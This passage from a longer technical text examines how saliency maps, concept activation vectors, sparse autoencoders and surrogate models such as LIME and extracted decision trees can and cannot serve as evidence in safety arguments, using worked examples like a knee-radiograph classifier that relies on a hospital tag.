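| 2 | **12** | **8** | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The mass accuracy is (16 + 14 + 12 + 8) ÷ 100, or 50%. The four highest scores are 30, 16, 14 and 12, and three of them are in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 75%. The map counts as a miss in the pointing game. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the map could report either a good or a bad result.

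The measures also need one positive score per pixel, while many methods produce a positive or negative score for each of a pixel's red, green and blue values. If those scores are +5, −5 and 0, their sum is 0 but the sum of their squares is 50. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each method and measure. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but in a safety argument the developer has to choose the formula before seeing the results.

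A score means little without a chance baseline. The joint fills a quarter of the grid above, so a map with equal scores everywhere would have a mass accuracy of 25%. If pixels are ranked at random, the expected rank accuracy is also the mask's share of the image.

That comparison changes how one reads Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained 11 image classifiers on three datasets with masks and applied five explanation methods to 600 test images for each model and dataset. The ranges below cover every model and method:

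| Dataset | Average share of image inside mask | Rank accuracy | Classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 18.1% | 19.5% to 37.7% | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Pets | 29.7% | 29.3% to 45.8% | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.9% to 3.3% | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Many of these maps were hardly better than chance, even for classifiers that were almost perfect. On average, at least 96% of the highest-scoring pixels in the pneumothorax images were outside the mask. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the tiny masks may have lowered the scores, and that the classifiers may have relied on something outside the annotated regions. The maps could also be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a model's errors from an attribution method's errors.

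### The sample and the pass mark

An average over many images can hide a fault in a rare group. Suppose the developer measures 1,000 radiographs. The 950 from ordinary scanners have an average mass accuracy of 80%, and the 50 from a portable scanner have an average of 10%. The overall average is 76.5%, so the classifier would meet a pass mark of 70%, even though its maps for the portable scanner mostly highlight areas outside the joint.

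The remedy is to sample each condition separately and require each one to pass. The conditions should come from the hazard analysis and might include hospital, scanner, disease severity, metal implants, and whether a tag is present. If only one radiograph in 200 comes from the portable scanner, a random sample of 300 would contain one or two, so the assurance team has to seek out more. If it finds 59 and all pass, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such images would fail.

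A complete criterion for the knee classifier might read:

"For each hospital and scanner model, at least 95 of 100 held-out radiographs will have a mass accuracy of 50% or more, computed from the positive scores of integrated gradients with a black baseline."

The 50% criterion still needs a justification. The team can look for one by training two trial classifiers, one that relies on the tag and one that has never seen a tag, and computing the maps for both. If the tag-reading classifier also reaches 50%, the criterion is useless and the team has to change it before testing the real classifier. This method calibrates the test only for the shortcut that the team planted.

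### Why a high score may mean little

Arras and colleagues point out that always choosing the centre of the image does well in the pointing game, because the object is usually there. Knee radiographs are also centred on the knee, so a classifier's saliency maps can score well for the same reason. The developer should therefore run the same measurement on a fixed blob in the centre of every image, and the classifier's maps must beat it by a clear margin.

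Some methods also highlight much the same pixels whatever the classifier's answer. Selvaraju and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation, to compute maps for a photograph containing a cat and a dog. The maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Such a map shows the visible detail in the photograph but gives little evidence of why the network chose one label over the other. The network's architecture can also shape a map, so tests of faithfulness replace the trained weights with random ones and check that the map changes.

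Arras and colleagues tried to remove these problems with artificial scenes. Each of their 10,000 images shows three to ten solid shapes placed at random on a plain grey surface, and the network has to answer a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background contains no information, and the question determines which object matters, so a map that outlines every object scores badly. Success on this test is a good reason to consider a method, but it doesn't qualify the method for a knee classifier, which is a different network with different images.

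A low score can also be misleading, because a classifier may use an object's surroundings. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep. A faithful saliency map for the second error would highlight only the grass.

### Vision transformers and detectors

Much of this work began with convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses attention weights to control how information passes between them. It has no final convolutional layer, so Cedro and Chlebus adapted Grad-CAM by taking the values from a layer in the last block and rearranging them into a grid. On the pet images, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy was about 31% for the two transformers, barely above the 29.7% expected by chance, and 36% to 46% for the convolutional networks.

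Attention weights are a convenient but incomplete explanation of a model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues warned, about an earlier type of network, that attention is only one of the routes by which an input can affect an output. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compares explanation methods for vision transformers by deleting the 196 patches of each image one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and taking the difference between the areas under the two output curves. A larger difference is better. On one two-class dataset, attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, scored 0.15. LRP scored 0.40, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.46.

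*HiLRP* (2026) reports a broader test of 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. The paper proposes a rival method, so its authors had an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the other findings. *HiLRP* also found that one popular faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that different faithfulness measures often conflict. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes another method for transformers, evaluates maps by deleting pixels and by measuring the share of attribution inside a box around the object. A box is more lenient than an outline because it also counts the background in its corners.

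In a safety argument, evidence about an attribution method therefore doesn't apply to a new architecture. A larger model of the same type also needs new measurements. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of the effect of model size and found that the largest model in a family had significantly better localisation in only 11. Most of the differences they found were small.

An object detector raises a further difficulty because it outputs many boxes, each with a class score and coordinates. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output, so the developer has to specify which number each map explains. A map for one box's "pedestrian" score doesn't explain the box's position. If the detector misses a pedestrian, which is the failure that matters most, there may be no box to explain. The developer would then have to choose an internal score near the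 missed person and justify the choice.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which part of the image influenced the classifier. If the map highlights the joint, the classifier might be responding to the narrowed space between the bones, the texture of the bone, or a brightness level peculiar to one scanner, all of which are in the same place. A radiologist would accept the first as a reason for diagnosing arthritis and reject the last, but the mass accuracy could be the same in all three cases.

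Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Grad-CAM, easily located a cat but that its coarse map left unclear why the network had called it a "tiger cat". They combined it with a more detailed map, which picked out the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. A person still has to look at those pixels and decide whether "stripes" is the right description, since the network might be using only their contrast. Combining the colour channels into one score also removes information about whether red or blue mattered.

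Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores were negative inside the lesions and positive around their edges, so the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A developer could test this hypothesis by sharpening or softening the edges, while leaving the lesions where they are, and checking whether the grade changes.

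The limit is less severe for text and tables, where each input already has a name and nobody needs to interpret its location. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and the scores showed that it treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. But the scores still don't show how the inputs combine. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their work doesn't address the interactions between features or the logic the network applies to them. A high score for a patient's breathing rate, for instance, doesn't show whether the model would respond sensibly to the same rate in a patient with a different illness.

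## Producing evidence with concept analysis

A heatmap over the joint does not show which property of the joint the knee classifier uses, so the developer can use concept analysis to test for a property that a radiologist has named, such as "joint-space narrowing".

### Concept activation vectors

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). For the knee classifier, the developer would take these steps:

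1. Collect radiographs that show the concept, here narrowed joints, and a set of random radiographs.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations, which are the numbers that the units of one chosen layer produce.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.
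4. For each arthritic radiograph, calculate how fast the arthritis score rises as the activations move slightly in the direction v.
5. Report the share of those radiographs for which the score rises.

In symbols, with a for the activations of radiograph x and h(a) for the arthritis score that the rest of the network computes from them:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = arthritic radiographs with S(x) > 0 ÷ all arthritic radiographs

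Suppose the layer has only two units and the boundary is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 5. The vector v is then (0.6, 0.8). For five arthritic radiographs, the calculation might be:

| Radiograph | Gradient of the arthritis score | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| E | (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |

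Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. Radiograph B counts as much as radiograph A, and the score would still be 0.8 if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller. It therefore doesn't mean that narrowing accounts for 80% of the output or would change 80% of the diagnoses.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random counterexamples and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras. The developer can also compare the score with those of random concepts, which use random images as concept examples. If random concepts average 0.6 in some layer, a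 score of 0.6 for narrowing in that layer is not evidence that the network is sensitive to narrowing.

The score can also vary a lot from one vector to the next because each image counts only as positive or negative. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that this variance may not vanish, and that averaging the scores of several vectors takes more computation and gives underconfident results.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people shown heatmaps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with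 50% for guessing. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV when the candidate concepts are few and obvious, but the experimenters had supplied both candidates.

### Decodable and used

A concept is decodable if a simple classifier can detect it from the network's activations. The network uses the concept if changing it changes the output. Step 3 above tests only whether the concept is decodable. If a developer reports that "the network has learned joint-space narrowing" because the separator was 95% accurate, they have not shown that the network uses joint-space narrowing to make its diagnosis.

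A layer might have two units, where a₁ measures narrowing and a₂ is 1 if the radiograph has a hospital tag and 0 otherwise. If the rest of the network outputs h = a₁, the tag is perfectly decodable from the layer but has no effect on the output.

Steps 4 and 5 are supposed to tell the two apart. The gradient is (1, 0) for every radiograph, so with the correct tag vector, (0, 1), the sensitivity is exactly 0. Suppose, however, that the tagged examples come mostly from the orthopaedic hospital and have narrower joints on average. The separator may then lean slightly towards a₁, giving a vector of about (0.1, 0.995). The sensitivity becomes 0.1 for every radiograph, and the TCAV score is 1.0, the highest possible, even though the tag has no effect. If the tagged examples had healthier knees instead, and the separator leaned the other way, the score would be 0.

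Repeating the test with new random counterexamples may not help, because the tagged examples stay the same and the vector may be biased in the same direction each time. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found this weakness in controlled experiments. When the model was insensitive to a concept, the score should have been about 0.5, but vectors from a support vector machine, the linear classifier usually used for this, could give arbitrary scores.

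As a precaution, the developer takes one set of radiographs and digitally adds the tag to a copy of each, so that the joints are the same on both sides of the separator. Since each pair of images differs only in the tag, she should also use them to run the intervention test and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Locating a concept in the network

Kim and colleagues used the separator's accuracy in each layer as a rough guide to where a network learns a concept. Colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to decode in later layers.

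A developer can also find out where in the image a layer represents the concept. Instead of one separator for the whole image, she fits a separator that labels each cell in a convolutional layer's grid as "joint space" or not, using outlines that a radiologist has drawn. The usual measure of success is intersection over union:

IoU = cells in both the prediction and the outline ÷ cells in either

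If the separator marks five cells and the outline covers four, with three in both, the IoU is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. For a pedestrian detector, the concept might be "leg". A high IoU on new images shows only that the concept is decodable, but it is stronger evidence than a high accuracy for whole images, because a separator for whole images could detect legs from the pavement around them.

### Layers, entangled concepts and position

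*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests how TCAV can mislead. Many of its experiments use Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. Elements was designed so that a network must use certain concepts to be accurate, which means the correct explanation of an accurate network is known.

The result can depend on the layer. For one class in Elements, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although separators could decode shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. To see how common such conflicts were, Nicolson and colleagues calculated:

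agreement = |2 × (share of layers scoring above random concepts) − 1|

If three of four layers score above random, the agreement is 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, but agreement was 0.5 or lower in 23% of results for Elements and 14% for ImageNet. The assurance team should therefore choose the layers, method and pass mark in advance and report them all.

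Entangled concepts are harder to deal with. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", but it also gave one to "red". The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so the researchers think it probably did not use colour. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, and the score for one included the effect of the other. However, perfect accuracy does not quite rule out a small influence of colour. Recolouring the triangles would test this more directly.

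The knee classifier has the same problem, because arthritis and the tag occur together in its data. The developer can compare vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the vectors for "narrowing" and "tag" are similar, a high score for narrowing could be partly due to the tag.

Vectors can also depend on position. When Nicolson and colleagues collected examples with stripes only on the left, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". They used such vectors to show that a network trained to find striped triangles on the left was sensitive to stripes there, while its scores for stripes on the right were often no different from random. In a safety argument, the danger is that a vector covers fewer cases than its name suggests. A vector built from examples with tags in the top left corner may miss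 the effect of a tag at the bottom right, so the examples have to cover every position where the tag could appear.

### The choice of examples

The melanoma classifier in the same paper shows how a bad result can look convincing. Nicolson and colleagues trained the network on skin images, reached an AUC of 0.91, and used TCAV to test clinical concepts such as irregular streaks. Irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many concepts scored consistently across layers.

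The vectors behind those scores were poor. With random images as counterexamples, the separators for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, little better than guessing. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but it also made the vector for "regular vascular structures" more similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both vectors used the same counterexamples. They concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

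Separators for three possible shortcuts (rulers, dark borders and dark corners) were 80% to 90% accurate, but the TCAV scores were still hard to interpret. The score at one layer suggested that a ruler made a malignant result more likely, and the score at another suggested that it made one less likely, even though the accuracy of the two separators differed by less than one percentage point. An assessor should therefore ask for the separator's accuracy on held-out images, the source of the counterexamples and the similarity between related concepts, as well as the TCAV score.

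### Concept bottleneck models

Post hoc tests of whether a network uses a concept are fragile, so some developers build the concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts a score for each named concept and a second part produces a diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist can read the scores and correct a wrong one. The retinal system that Ward and Habli examined has a similar structure but uses a segmentation map instead of a list of concepts.

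The diagnosis of such a model depends on the concept scores by construction. The remaining doubt is whether a score contains only what its name says. Suppose the bottleneck of a knee classifier gives these scores for "joint-space narrowing":

| Radiograph | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Normal joint | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept score is right every time. But the tag has leaked into the score, and if the second part reports arthritis for any score above 0.15, every healthy patient with a tag gets a false diagnosis. A file that showed 100% concept accuracy would not reveal this problem. Leakage is more likely when the developer trains both parts together, because any extra information that improves the final diagnosis then also lowers the training error.

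Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example. It would not help if the tag could push a score across the threshold, so the developer should also add and remove the tag and measure how far each concept score moves. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and others, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?*, which found that these models sometimes predict a concept from information far from the object of interest.

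### Concepts that nobody named

Every method so far requires a person to name the concept. Automatic concept discovery reverses the order: an algorithm looks for recurring patterns in the activations and a person, or a language model, names them afterwards. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations a as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds a from z:

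z = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

training loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer entries of z active. Each entry is a candidate concept, and its column in W₂ is the concept's direction. A person names each candidate by looking at the images that activate it most.

Candidates could be useful for safety because one might turn out to be a tag that nobody had thought of. But the training loss rewards accurate rebuilding with few active entries, which doesn't require a candidate to match any human concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists known failures: one concept can split across several candidates, and concepts that often occur together can merge into a single candidate. Someone could easily label a merged candidate for "narrowed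 joint with tag" as just "narrowed joint".

### Tests against random baselines

If the candidates are real, they should clearly beat random ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on language models by preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. Either they fixed the candidates' directions at random values, or they let the directions move only a little from a random start, or they fixed the weights that decide when each candidate is active. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B:

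| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Activation weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Recognising a topic from the best single candidate (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability by having one language model write a description of each candidate and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The fully trained version scored 0.90, and the version with directions near random scored 0.88.

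Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" the trained autoencoders. No baseline came close on every measure. Across all comparisons, the trained version was significantly better at recognising topics in 21 of 30 cases and at changing facts in 20 of 30, with only three training runs per version. Still, the gaps are small enough that a good score is weak evidence that any particular candidate is real. Among 73,728 candidates, some will correlate with a given topic by chance.

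A second experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known concepts. When some concepts were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered concepts were almost all among the most frequent. This bias is a problem for a safety argument because the dangerous concept may be rare, such as an implant or a scanner fault that appears in one image in a thousand.

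Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, autoencoders trained on a random model got interpretability scores similar to those from a trained one. Candidates from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, but the interpretability score does not capture this difference. *SAEBench* (2025) made a similar comparison and found only slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained model, but much better results on most tests that used labelled concepts, apparently because of the labels.

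The evidence for image models is thinner. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that autoencoders matched labelled objects better than older ways of decomposing activations on almost every measure, but this is not a comparison with random baselines. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the standard interpretability measures for image autoencoders did not correlate with one another or with an automated score that they had checked in a user study.

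Klotz and colleagues offer the most useful test for safety work. They made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the candidates matched to that attribute switched on or off correctly. Of the measures they examined, only this test and their score for matching candidates to labels reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They designed both measures, so independent replication would be useful. They also found that a larger list of candidates improved the match with the labels but tended to worsen the response to edited images.

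Passing this test shows only that a candidate is decodable. The bird's stripes activate it, but the classifier might identify the species from the beak. To show that the classifier uses the stripes, someone has to edit them and measure the classifier's output as well.

### Claims that concept evidence suits

Concept analysis is best suited to claims about a named property and a whole class of images. The claim that the classifier encodes joint-space narrowing needs only a separator that is accurate on held-out radiographs from each hospital. The claim that the arthritis score is sensitive to narrowing needs TCAV scores that are higher than those for random concepts in every layer chosen in advance, and concept vectors that pass the checks on accuracy, entanglement and position. Both claims are part of the ability claim, that the classifier can use the joint to recognise arthritis. Neither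 establishes how often the classifier does so, so a claim such as "the classifier uses the joint on 95% of radiographs" still needs intervention tests.

To support the claim that the classifier has no shortcut, TCAV can test only the shortcuts on the developer's list. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could detect a visible shortcut, such as a tag, if the user named it beforehand. A sparse autoencoder may add candidates to the list, but finding none is very little evidence that the classifier has no shortcut.

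TCAV is also good at explaining known errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often graded mild cases too high. A type of aneurysm that belongs to the higher grade had a relatively high TCAV score for the mild grade, which was consistent with the error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 specialists, who generally found explanation methods helpful for revealing biases and failures during development. Fresz and colleagues expect the methods to have a limited effect on certification, because certification depends on complete and correct information about the system. They also point out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing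 whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts, and that this analysis can serve as a pass/fail criterion. A TCAV score could contribute to such a criterion if the developer confirmed the result by editing the images.

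## Using surrogates, or a model that is readable by design

Concept analysis tests one named property at a time, so it doesn't show how a model combines several. A surrogate's rules or weights can show this, but they belong to a separate model, not the one the hospital or vehicle runs.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a surrogate around one input. For an image, LIME works as follows:

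1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Select a few patches, such as ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which of them are visible.

The fit minimises this loss, subject to the limit on the number of patches:

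loss = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the complex model's output for copy z, and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction from z′, the list of patches visible in that copy. D is the distance between z and the original image x, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The choice of σ can decide what the explanation shows. Suppose a radiograph has a diseased joint and a hospital tag, and the classifier outputs 1 if it finds either of them and 0 otherwise. Let D² be the number of grey patches. A linear fit to all four versions of the image gives:

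| Weight of a copy with one grey patch | Coefficient of the joint | Coefficient of the tag | Average weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (distance ignored) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

The narrowest neighbourhood has the smallest error and also the smallest coefficient for the tag. Its surrogate predicts 0.83 when both patches are grey, but the classifier outputs 0. A developer who chose σ for the best fit would therefore hide the classifier's reliance on the tag. She should state σ in the safety argument and repeat the fit with wider neighbourhoods. She should also repeat it with new random copies, since *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty.

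LIME did well in its original tests. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to simple classifiers whose important features they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted this classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The researchers had planted this shortcut, and snow is easy to recognise in a picture.

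LIME explains how a model classifies an image by hiding parts of the picture, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A scanner's contrast setting would cause the same difficulty in a radiograph. LIME's explanations, like SHAP's, can also be deliberately manipulated, so they need a separate test of faithfulness.

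### Extracting a decision tree

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, build a global surrogate in the form of a decision tree. They first estimate how the training inputs are distributed. The tree starts as a single leaf, and the algorithm splits one leaf at a time. To choose a split, it generates new inputs that would reach that leaf, runs the complex model on them, and finds the feature and threshold with the largest gain:

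gain = H(leaf) − H(left branch) − H(right branch)

H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²)

C stands for the conditions that lead to a leaf or branch, and the sum runs over the possible outputs y. H, the weighted impurity, is 0 when the model gives the same output for every input that meets those conditions. Each split reduces the impurity as much as any single split can, but the finished tree may not be the best of its size.

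The tag-reading classifier at the two invented hospitals reports arthritis for half the radiographs, so H starts at 0.5. A split on the tag reduces H to 0, and a split on joint-space width reduces it to about 0.25. The algorithm would therefore choose the tag if the developer had listed it as a feature. If she had listed only joint measurements, the algorithm would choose joint-space width and produce the misleading tree described earlier.

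The usual measure of success is:

fidelity = held-out inputs on which surrogate and model agree ÷ held-out inputs tested

Bastani and colleagues use this measure for a controller in the mountain car task, where their tree agreed with the controller on 81.3% of inputs. For diagnostic models they use the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Their trees scored 0.956 against a neural network for breast cancer but only 0.842 against one for prostate cancer.

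They also extracted ten trees from a single diabetes model and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 generated inputs for each split, 52% of the corresponding nodes matched, and 67% matched with 20,000. An assessor who reads one extracted tree is therefore seeing one of several that extraction could have produced from the same model. The developer should repeat the extraction and rely only on rules that keep appearing.

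### Equal fidelity, different features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still mislead readers about which features the model uses. This contradicts what Osbert Bastani and colleagues had reasoned two years earlier, that a tree that closely approximates a model also mirrors its computation.

The invented hospitals show how. Suppose specialists referred every patient at the orthopaedic hospital and none at the clinic. Two surrogates for the tag-reading classifier might be:

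- "Report arthritis if the radiograph has a tag."
- "Report arthritis if a specialist referred the patient."

The tag rule and the referral rule both agree with the classifier on every radiograph from the two hospitals. A doctor would reject the tag rule but might accept the referral rule, even though the classifier never receives the referral record. Erasing the tag would separate the two rules, but more data from the same hospitals would not, because the tag and the referral always occur together there.

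Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how a surrogate affects people's trust in a model, using a readable classifier that based bail decisions partly on race and gender. They searched for a surrogate that omitted both features and included ones that experts expected to see, such as previous time in jail. Specialists in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this surrogate than when they saw the classifier itself.

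The researchers set out to mislead, but a developer could mislead people by accident if she tried several surrogates and kept the one that looked most sensible. To check for this, she can fit one surrogate that is allowed to use the tag and another that isn't. If the two have the same fidelity, neither can show whether the classifier uses the tag, so she needs an intervention test.

### Fidelity in hazardous scenes

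A surrogate can also be wrong exactly where safety depends on it. Suppose a developer compares a braking model with its surrogate over 10,000 road scenes, of which 100 are hazardous:

| Scenes | Number | Surrogate agrees with model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Hazardous | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

In each of the 100 hazardous scenes, a pedestrian might step into the road, and the surrogate might brake when the model does not. A reviewer who studied the surrogate would find a sound braking rule, but the vehicle, which the model controls, would hit all 100 pedestrians.

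The lowest fidelity that the hazardous scenes could have is:

lowest hazardous fidelity = 1 − (1 − overall fidelity) ÷ hazardous share

If the result is negative, the lowest value is 0. If 1% of scenes are hazardous, an overall fidelity of 99.9% guarantees only 90% fidelity in those scenes. The developer should therefore measure fidelity separately in the hazardous scenes. As with the radiographs from the portable scanner, she has to find or stage them, because a random sample would need about 30,000 scenes to include 300 hazardous ones.

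Judging surrogates by how often they agree with the original model can even favour the worse of two. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves this with an artificial control task. A controller starts in the middle of a row of positions. The best policy moves left and then, just before the end, turns down to collect the largest reward. A surrogate that always moves left copies every action except that turn but earns nothing, while one that always moves right copies almost none of the actions but earns nearly as much as the best policy.

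Their method, VIPER, gives each training state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the original controller can expect from state s. Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a, and the minimum is over all possible actions. The weight is large in states where the wrong action would lose a lot of reward. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while a method based on plain agreement needed 7,967.

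The safety argument also has to state the conditions under which the surrogate is faithful to the original model. In GSN, a context might read, "Fidelity measured for daytime scenes in two cities, at speeds up to 50 km/h." An assessor can then see that the surrogate supports no claim about driving at night.

### Verifying a surrogate in place of the model

Verification tools can prove that a small decision tree meets a safety property for every state in a region, which is often impossible for a large network. But a surrogate tree and the network it approximates can have different faults, so a proof about the tree does not establish that the network is safe. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. Both played perfectly in tests, but verification showed that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen.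 The network did not have that fault, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

A proof about a surrogate supports a claim about the original model only if someone has bounded the difference between the two. In *Bridging Dimensions* (2023), Geng, Baldauf and colleagues do this for controllers that use camera images. They train small networks to imitate the image controller, using physical quantities such as position and velocity as inputs, and calculate every state the system could reach under the small networks' control. Then they run the system under each controller from the same random starting points, record the largest gap between the two trajectories in each run, and widen the reachable region to allow for these gaps.

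A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the allowance. The developer sorts the gaps from k runs and takes the one with rank:

r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

α is the acceptable probability of exceeding the bound. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, r is 95. If the 95th smallest gap is 0.2 metres, and the small controller always stays at least 0.5 metres from a barrier, then the image controller will stay at least 0.3 metres away with a probability of at least 95%.

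This guarantee applies only to starting points drawn the same way as those in the test runs. Geng and colleagues also assume that the camera always produces the same image for a given state. Up to 5% of runs may exceed the bound, and those could again be the hazardous ones, so the developer should calculate a separate bound for hazardous starting points.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box. She reasons that if an explanation matched a model completely, nobody would need the original model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell in advance where.

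Rudin illustrates the danger with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

She also rejects the belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Simpler models also reduce clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

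Rudin conjectures, on theoretical grounds, that a finite dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably includes a readable one. Even if she is right, the readable model might rely on a shortcut, but an assessor could see the shortcut in the model's rules.

### The replies about accuracy and pixels

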